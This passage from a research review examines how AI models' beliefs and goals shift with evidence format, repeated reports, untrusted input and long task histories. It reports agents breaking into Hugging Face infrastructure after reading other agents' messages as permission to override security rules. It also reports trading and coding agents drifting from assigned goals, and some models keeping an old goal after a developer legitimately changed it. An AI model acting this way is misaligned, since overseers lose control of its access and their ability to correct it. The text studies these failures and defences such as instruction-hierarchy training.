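Several studies have run parts of this test, mostly the part that connects beliefs to decisions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds several decisions from a single switching point. For a switching point of 2/3, a model might be offered insurance that costs 100 and pays 150 if an event happens, or a bet with a stake of 100 and a net win of 50. Other versions replace the amounts with a statement that one kind of error is twice as bad as the other. A coherent agent would accept the insurance and the bet at the same credences.

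Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 different outputs about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The outputs included probabilities, plain decisions, and decisions with stated thresholds, error penalties or betting odds. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which were also more sensitive to how the decision was framed.

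For decisions with a stated threshold τ, their model of the choice is

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where z is the inferred belief and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). The number β measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief, and α measures any general tendency to act. If α is zero, the model switches at the stated threshold. If τ is 2/3 and α/β is 0.69, it switches at 1/2 instead. A researcher could therefore fit α separately in each context. A change in α, with the belief properly measured, would be the mark of a changed desire.

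However, the prompts in these decisions specified how bad each error was or when to act. The decisions therefore tested whether a model can apply someone else's priorities to its own beliefs. They did not measure what the model wants when nobody tells it how much each error matters.

The only assumption Yamin and colleagues make about what a model wants is that its utilities do not depend on the context. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of disease. If the ones it decides to treat are ill more often than the rest, its decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. An agent that reported and acted at random would show no such difference, so Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to shift systematically with the reported beliefs. Across four medical settings,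 the reported probabilities left out some of the information behind the models' decisions, though not much in the strongest models.

These results are encouraging for a test of fixed desires, which requires a usable measure of belief. Smolin and Wilder find that a capable model's stated probability is a relatively good one. But the test also depends on how far a model's belief moves when new evidence is added to a case, and neither study measured this.

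### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two agents can give the same probability but respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose each agent starts by treating every possible rate of heads for a coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%. One more head raises the probability to 60% after the two tosses, but only to about 51% after the 40.

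Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave a model evidence with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. Over many such cases, they fitted the model's final estimate to

c + aπ + Sκ

and calculated the weight as w = m × a/S. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so the weight is 64. An observer with an a of 0.5 and an S of 0.35 gives the old evidence a weight of only about 23. Because the weight is a ratio, it stays the same for a model that pulls all its estimates towards 50%.

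The old evidence was either a list of 64 coin flips or a summary giving the number of heads and tails. Both carry the same information about the coin, so a model should give each the weight of 64 observations. Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

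Li and colleagues also compared lists and summaries that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In another, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. In these five models, the estimate before the added tosses was therefore not enough to predict how far they would move it.

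The wording of the question also mattered. Asking for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses should be equivalent to asking for the chance of heads on the next one. But Qwen3-8B gave a source's reported rate of heads as much weight as 288 observations under the first question and 10 under the second. When the prompt told the models to assume a particular rate, none of the six revised it when asked about the next 100 tosses, but four did when asked about the next toss, treating the instruction as evidence. This is a problem for any experiment that asks a model to suppose something, because the model may not keep the supposition fixed.

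Reasoning removed most of the difference between lists and summaries. The three models that Li and colleagues tested with reasoning usually wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer from the total. Lists and summaries were then each worth 58 to 67 observations. The answers also followed the written count when it was wrong. This result fits well with Li and colleagues' proposal that the models store no count of their evidence and have to recover it by rereading the text.

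The finding applies to some current systems more than others. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the list and the summary each a weight close to 64, though Claude almost always reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave the list a weight of 67 to 72 and the summary 39 to 49. So some of the strongest models handle countable evidence well, but coin tosses are an unusually easy case because every observation counts the same.

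### Sources of stated reliability

The reports that the file agent receives are more like testimony than coin tosses. Li and colleagues tested how models handle testimony by telling them that a source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time and had reported a particular chance of heads. Their ideal observer assumes that the source is either right or uninformative, and that an uninformative report leaves the chance at 50%. If the source reports 75%, the observer should estimate 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 74%, for the more reliable source, and about 64% for the other.

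The observer should also be ready to stop trusting either source. If only four of the next 16 tosses are heads, the chance that even the more reliable source was right falls to about 1%, and the estimate should drop to about 28%. If 12 are heads, the chance of having been right rises to 99% for the more reliable source and 82% for the other.

Only one of the six local models, Qwen3-32B, both discounted the less reliable source from the start and dropped its report when the evidence contradicted it. Even this model discounted too little, as its initial estimates followed the less reliable source's reports with a slope of 0.82, compared with 0.55 for the ideal observer. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Qwen3-8B discounted the less reliable source from the start when asked about the next toss, but not when asked about the next 100.

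Reasoning helped less with reported rates than with counts. A rate doesn't come with a number of observations, so the model has to decide how to treat the source. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and answered from the new tosses alone. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, while Qwen3.5-122B often just mixed the reported rate with the new evidence. In Noor and Yang's terms, the models used different theories of how the source might go wrong, and each model sometimes switched theories between answers.

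Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, responded to a wider range of evidence. On science questions, the models reported more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post or an individual. Accurate evidence also raised their confidence. But adding negated versions of half the sentences to that evidence had little effect, so GPT-3.5-turbo was as confident with contradictory evidence as with accurate evidence alone. Irrelevant text, which should have made no difference, lowered its average confidence from 85% to 71%.

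In one test, Kim and colleagues gave the models the correct answer along with a poor reason for it, such as a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% to 85%, but its average stated confidence stayed at about 84%. This is relevant to how beliefs lead to choices because the model followed the source when it answered without reporting more confidence in its answers.

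The other comparisons are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues measured each model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If a model changed its answer after reading conflicting evidence and was confident in the new one, it would appear to have ignored the evidence, even though its confidence in the original answer had fallen sharply. A better measure would track the probability of one fixed answer throughout.

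### One report repeated many times

The last row of predictions for the file agent concerned four copies of one report. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat copies as new evidence. The prompts described yes-or-no questions, sources with known records, and reports that either introduced a new observation or passed on an old one. Suppose a source has been right eight times and wrong twice, and nothing else is known about its reliability. One report from it should raise a credence from 50% to 75%. An agreeing report from a second, independent source with the same record should raise it to 90%, but a copy of the first report should leave it at 75%.

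Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to give the correct probabilities for individual sets of reports. After eight further reports that only passed on old evidence, the models' scores still moved by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to raise a credence from 50% to 73%. In the file agent, that rise would cross the switching point of 2/3. An observer who knew that the owner had sent only one message might conclude that the agent had become keener to delete files.

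A different training method cut the drift by 89% to 91%. It rewarded the models for keeping the same score when a report added no evidence and for changing it by the right amount when a report did. Without the second reward, a model could avoid drift by ignoring every new report. The trained models became much better at telling copies from new observations in closely matched prompts, and they responded to new evidence about as accurately as before. The gains held in a simulation where a model's claims were repeated more often when it was more confident.

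The prompt always stated which reports were copies, though. A model that reads five web pages with the same claim usually has to work out for itself whether they share a source. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to use information about shared sources, but this helps only if someone supplies that information or the model can find it.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Gu and colleagues approach the problem from the side of desires. They asked models to endorse or reject a general principle, then gave them specific choices that the principle seemed to settle. The first answer is a stated preference and the second a revealed one. There were 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several specific versions. For each principle, the deviation is

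D = |P(follows the principle in context) − P(endorses the principle)|

A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and followed it in half the specific cases would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose in specific cases but gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

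They report a second measure, KL divergence, on which GPT-4.1 deviated more than Gemini, and infer that context affects GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. That inference does not follow, because both measures use the same choice frequencies. KL divergence just gives more weight to departures from a principle that the model had endorsed almost every time.

The examples are also weaker evidence of changed desires than the terms "stated" and "revealed" suggest. In one, GPT agreed that people prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner. It then chose the better-looking option when told to be Peter, but the richer one when told to be Kate. The first answer expressed a belief about what people prefer, while the other two were given in character. A model could give all three without any change in what it wanted if it believed that men and women differ on average, a belief that may well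 be a stereotype.

In another example, GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two people. This looks more like a preference, but the two cases differ in how many people the car would kill. Someone who thinks that killing is somewhat worse than letting die could swerve in the first case and not in the second. To show that a conditional desire had changed, Gu and colleagues would have needed to vary the setting while keeping the numbers killed and saved the same.

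GPT's explanations did not settle the question either. When asked about Kate's choice, GPT gave compatibility and long-term stability as reasons but did not mention the change from Peter to Kate, which was what had altered the answer. Gu and colleagues rightly conclude that a plausible reason from a model is poor evidence of what caused its choice.

### What unstable beliefs imply about desires

If a model's beliefs carry different weights in different formats, an observer can easily mistake a change of belief for a change of desire. Suppose the file agent has information about 64 similar files, of which the owner wanted 48 deleted. It then learns about 16 more, of which she wanted 4 deleted. If the agent weights all 80 cases equally, it puts the chance that she wants the next file deleted at 65%, just below the switching point of 2/3.

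When Qwen3.8-27B was asked for the expected number of heads, it gave 64 listed observations the weight of 38 and a summary of them the weight of 151. If the file agent weighted its evidence in the same way, its credence would be about 60% after reading the list, so it would keep the file, and about 70% after reading the summary, so it would delete it. An observer who assumed a credence of 65% both times would conclude that the switching point had moved from above 65% to below it, even though the agent's desires had not changed.

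This could easily happen in practice, because systems that work on long tasks often replace a full record with a summary to save space. The agent could then act differently even though the new context contains the same evidence and the same goal. Li and colleagues add that no fixed correction would solve the problem, since some models give a summary too much weight and others too little.

The coin experiments show that a model's beliefs can depend on features of a prompt that should make no difference. A changed choice is therefore weak evidence of a changed desire until researchers have measured the model's credence in the same context, with the evidence in the same form and the same opportunity to reason. The experiments do not directly explain why Claude ranked outcomes differently in a school essay, because that choice didn't require it to weigh a series of observations.

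Finding a constant switching point would be more informative than finding a moving one. If a model switched at 2/3 in essays, vlogs and bare questions, and after both good and doubtful reports, its conditional desires would be the natural explanation, because otherwise errors in the measured beliefs would have to cancel out changes in desire every time. A moving switching point might mean that the model wanted something different, or only that the researchers had measured its belief with the wrong question.

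## Whether untrusted input changes an agent's goals

On the view that conditional desires stay fixed, a document or tool result may change what an agent believes, but not what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the file agent opens a file and finds a request to delete the whole folder. The request is evidence about what its writer wants, and perhaps about what the owner wants. The agent should still delete a file only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the owner wants it deleted.

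This is harder over a long task, because most of what the agent reads comes from sources other than the person who set its goal. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) cites a recent failure in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they believed it might hold information useful for their evaluation tasks. Some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. On this account, the messages changed what the agents thought they were allowed to do, but not their aim of solving the tasks.

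### A trading agent under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's goal itself changed. They had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio for a fictional firm in a simulated stock market. The system prompt assigned each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. A competing goal, in this case maximising profit, called for different stocks. Each simulation step was one trading quarter.

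In one experiment, the agents worked for 30 quarters while receiving news of the fund's struggles, emails from unhappy stakeholders and unrelated technical questions. Once an agent had started to drift, it also received news that praised the fund's strategy. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was

share of budget invested in suitable stocks without pressure − the same share under pressure

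with negative results counted as zero. If an agent invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its score was 0.2.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agents that the stated goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

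The effect of the stronger prompt suggests that some of the drift was a change in the agent's belief about what it was meant to do. A manager told to maximise profit who then receives emails about pollution might reasonably conclude that the firm would want her to take some account of it. The stronger prompt rules out that interpretation of the instruction.

In a harder experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to the emissions goal, notice when the fund had reached a set target, and then return to reducing emissions. The profit-seeking phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues then scored the next ten quarters. They also added a measure of drift through inaction, which was how much more of the portfolio remained in unsuitable stocks than in a run without the profit-seeking phase.

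All four models drifted more after longer instrumental phases, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it only kept slightly too many stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more through inaction than through action. Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the drift, because the system prompt explicitly told the agents to sell high-emission stocks in the second phase.

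### Taking over a drifting run

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, using profit as the assigned goal. The newer models showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure to help the environment.

The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, gave the whole record to another model as its own history, and had it continue for ten more. They scored each quarter as

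0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

A portfolio entirely in suitable stocks scores 0, and one entirely in unsuitable stocks scores 1. Because the score reflects the current portfolio, a model could recover from its predecessor's mistakes.

Two further experiments help interpret the results. In one, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, so that the same model had to switch from the profit goal to the emissions goal. In the other, they gave the model a system prompt assigning the profit goal, followed directly by a user message assigning the emissions goal, with no other pressure.

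| Model | After taking over the drifting run | When the system prompt changes | When the user contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Adopts the new goal | Always follows the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Adopts the new goal | Always follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Recovers inconsistently | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
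| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recovers inconsistently | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Recovers inconsistently | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT models |

How could a model resist 30 quarters of pressure and then continue someone else's drift? Arike and colleagues had suggested part of the answer. Under direct pressure, an agent can stay on course just by repeating its earlier choices. After a takeover, the same habit keeps it off course. Suppose the log-odds that an agent makes a faithful choice are

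3 + 0.1 × (faithful past quarters − unfaithful past quarters)

This agent starts with a 95% chance of choosing faithfully. The chance rises to 99.8% after 30 faithful quarters but falls to 50% after 30 unfaithful ones. A test that starts with an empty record would make the agent look very reliable, but would not show how much of that reliability came from its own good record.

The record also includes messages praising GPT-4o mini's change of direction after it had drifted, so a model that takes over may infer that the firm approves. If the new model inherits a portfolio with 80% in unsuitable stocks and invests the remaining 20% correctly, it still scores 0.8. In the experiments with an instrumental phase, several models similarly bought the right stocks with new money but did not sell the unsuitable ones they already held. This broke an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, but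 it is weaker evidence of a changed goal than buying more of the wrong stocks would be.

Menon and colleagues also built an emergency-room simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Administrators' messages and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agent to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients the agent put in the wrong order, divided by the number it could have put in the wrong order. Because drift here means giving priority to the sickest patients, a low score shows that the agent obeyed its instructions, but not that it used good judgement. When models took over a run that was already drifting, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. When the run also included a change of goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning also failed to recover fully. The researchers suspect that the models did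 better in this simulation because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Every model tested dates from 2025 or earlier, and the main takeover experiment used only one drifting run. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the finding that a record can undo a model's apparent robustness.

### Imitation, belief or desire

Arike and colleagues tested what in a long record causes drift. When they replaced the instrumental phase with one message of the same length that only repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less in nearly every case, so length alone explains little. In another test, drift increased as they replaced more of the agents' earlier replies with random text.

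Random text contains no argument for profit and no evidence about what the firm wants, so imitation is the natural explanation for this result. The experiment shows that agents can drift from their goals by imitating their record, but not that they did so in the original runs. The models that drifted most in one experiment tended to drift most in the other, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

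A misunderstanding of the task explains some of the remaining drift. Menon and colleagues compared system prompts with and without an explicit statement that the budget included stocks the fund already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully after a takeover only when the prompt included the statement. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with it. Several identified the right goal in their messages but still failed to pursue it, which is hard to explain as a mistaken belief about the goal.

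In the experiment with the rewritten system prompt, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued to pursue profit after the developer had legitimately changed the goal. Resisting drift is therefore not always a good sign, because an agent that merely repeated its past behaviour would pass the direct-pressure test but fail this one.

Researchers can look for the influence of an agent's desires by swapping the goal they assign with the one the environment favours. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) did this with programming tasks in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave an agent a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and then 12 requests in a codebase whose comments contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and did so in every run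 by the ninth request. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency.

If the agents were only imitating their records, the value the rule favoured should not affect their drift. The asymmetry therefore suggests that values learnt in training affect drift. But the agents' beliefs could also explain it, because a warning about security gives them more reason than a complaint about speed to think the employer would want an exception. Researchers could test this by stating in the system prompt that the employer knows about the risk and wants the rule followed anyway. If the asymmetry persisted, desires would be the better explanation.

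Even then, the agent's desires may not have changed. GPT-5 mini may have valued security all along and concluded from the comments that more was at stake. Its conditional desires would then have stayed fixed, as Bradley's theory requires, but they would differ from the ones its developer assigned. Trained values also don't always favour caution. The model Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when it was given comments claiming that the data would be more useful without the rule.

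Researchers could separate imitation from belief by giving a model the record of the drift as a quoted log of another agent's work instead of as its own history. The log would contain the same evidence about the market and the firm, but the model would have no earlier behaviour to continue. If the drift disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause. If the drift remained, researchers could have the firm confirm the original goal. This should correct a mistaken belief about what the firm wants, but not a changed desire.

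### Value change over long conversations

Other researchers have measured changes in the values that models express during a conversation, without assigning the models a goal. These changes build up within a single context, unlike the differences between writing tasks.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after they debated, read or did research. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Reading long political texts had less effect, with Grok 4 changing its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research on the web, the figure was 1.7%.

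The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases. In longer tests of persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Checking a model's stated position early could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

Geng and colleagues call all these positions beliefs, although many are judgements about what is right. Changing them in response to a good argument isn't necessarily a fault. It is more worrying that the kind of argument made little difference to GPT-5. Its stated position changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model offered information, and in 64.4% when that model cited the views of prominent figures. The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 4, at 27.2% and 15.1%.

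Values that a developer sets in a prompt can also fade. In an experiment in *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told a model, before the first of 100 questions, to express either strong support for benevolence or strong opposition to it. They never repeated the instruction, and the model's answers gradually moved back towards neutral. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that even without such instructions, models express their values strongly at first and more mildly later, moving towards the user's values.

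By contrast, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found little drift when models played characters in a simulated society. In the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B, 6.4% of characters drifted by a strict measure and 2.4% by a lenient one. But the study compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. This would make a late change look smaller than it was.

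Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from a user's instructions stabilised over many turns, and that reminders of the goal reduced them. For example, if each turn adds 2 points of drift and removes 10% of the existing drift, the total will settle at 20 points. Reminders that halved the drift added each turn would lower the total to 10. A stable level can still be too high if the agent is taking irreversible actions.

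### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train models to rank instructions by source to try to keep untrusted text from setting the models' goals. Earlier research reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that just stating the ranking in the prompt helps little.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's training method. Its rule starts with every possible response and narrows them down using the instructions in the system, developer, user and tool messages, in that order. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave no possible response. For example, if the system message requires an answer in English and the user asks for a short answer, the model should give a short answer in English. If the user asks for French, it should still answer in English.

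The training tasks are deliberately easy, so that a model fails only if it handles the conflict badly. A high-ranking message contains a rule that a short program can check, such as a ban on a certain word. A second model writes lower-ranking messages to make the first model break the rule, and improves them by trial and error. The first model earns a reward for following the rule.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of planted instructions, the score rose from 44% to 100%. Human testers who could revise their attempts defeated the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%. But a model trained specifically to attack it became steadily more successful, so the perfect score on a fixed test does not mean that the problem is solved.

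A model can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden and penalised the model for refusing them. With these examples, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals was 95%, compared with 83% without them. The full training still slightly lowered users' preference scores for the model's replies, from 0.46 to 0.40.

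Chen and colleagues argue that existing training sets, including OpenAI's, lack examples in which two complete tasks conflict. In one of their examples, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The right response is to put the user's whole request inside the tags without carrying it out. The model has to treat the user's lower-ranking message as material to work on, which is close to what the fixed-desire view requires.

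They trained two small models on 9,544 such conflicts and tested them on more realistic ones. They scored each model by dividing its performance with a conflict by its performance without one, so a model that succeeded 60% of the time with a conflict and 80% without one would score 75%. The average score rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. They did not test attacks tailored to the trained models.

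Other methods focus more on resolving the conflict before or while the model acts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before they respond, about whether the instructions conflict. *HIPO* (2026) treats the system prompt as a constraint and trains the model to serve the user as well as it can within that constraint.

Ranking instructions by priority may do little to prevent inherited drift. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B was fairly good at putting the system prompt above a contradictory user message, but it readily continued a drifting run. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, but changed goals correctly when the system prompt changed. A ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, and the record of a drifting run may contain no such conflicts. The record consists largely of reports about the world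 and the model's own past actions, and the ranking that Guo and colleagues use assigns no rank to those actions.

### Learning when to rely on context

A model that never follows instructions in a document can still be misled by its claims. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions in four versions: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The misleading hint reduced accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points across 23 models. With that hint, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 10.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 12.0%.

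Training a model only to resist misleading hints can make it less accurate when hints are correct. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B this way, its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% it achieved with no hint. The model had apparently learnt to treat hints in general as unreliable.

Their own method starts with questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong after a misleading one. It then trains the model, on equal proportions of all four versions of each question, to prefer the correct response to the misled one. After training, misleading hints overturned 20.6% of Llama-3.2-3B's correct answers, down from 31.5%, and 16.3% of Qwen3-4B's, down from 35.0%. Llama still gained 8 points from a correct hint, compared with 9 before training, so it had not simply learnt to ignore hints. For Qwen, however, a warning in the prompt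 achieved most of the improvement without training. It reduced the share of overturned answers to 18.3%, but slightly lowered accuracy on questions with a correct hint or no added text.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, leave the model unchanged and add a debate before it answers. One copy of the model sees a passage and defends it, another argues from memory without seeing it, and a third judges whether the passage is reasonable. If the judge accepts the passage, the system gives the answer based on it. If the judge rejects it, the system answers from memory when the model is confident and otherwise declines to answer. With GPT-4o, accuracy on altered passages rose from 42% to 55%, but accuracy on genuine passages fell from 99% to 95%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the losses on genuine passages slightly outweighed the gains on altered ones.

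Researchers developed both methods on questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model should have trusted its context. This is much harder to judge when the context concerns what a user wants. If a trading agent receives an email suggesting that the firm's priorities have changed, the correct response depends on whether they have, and the agent may only be able to find out by asking.
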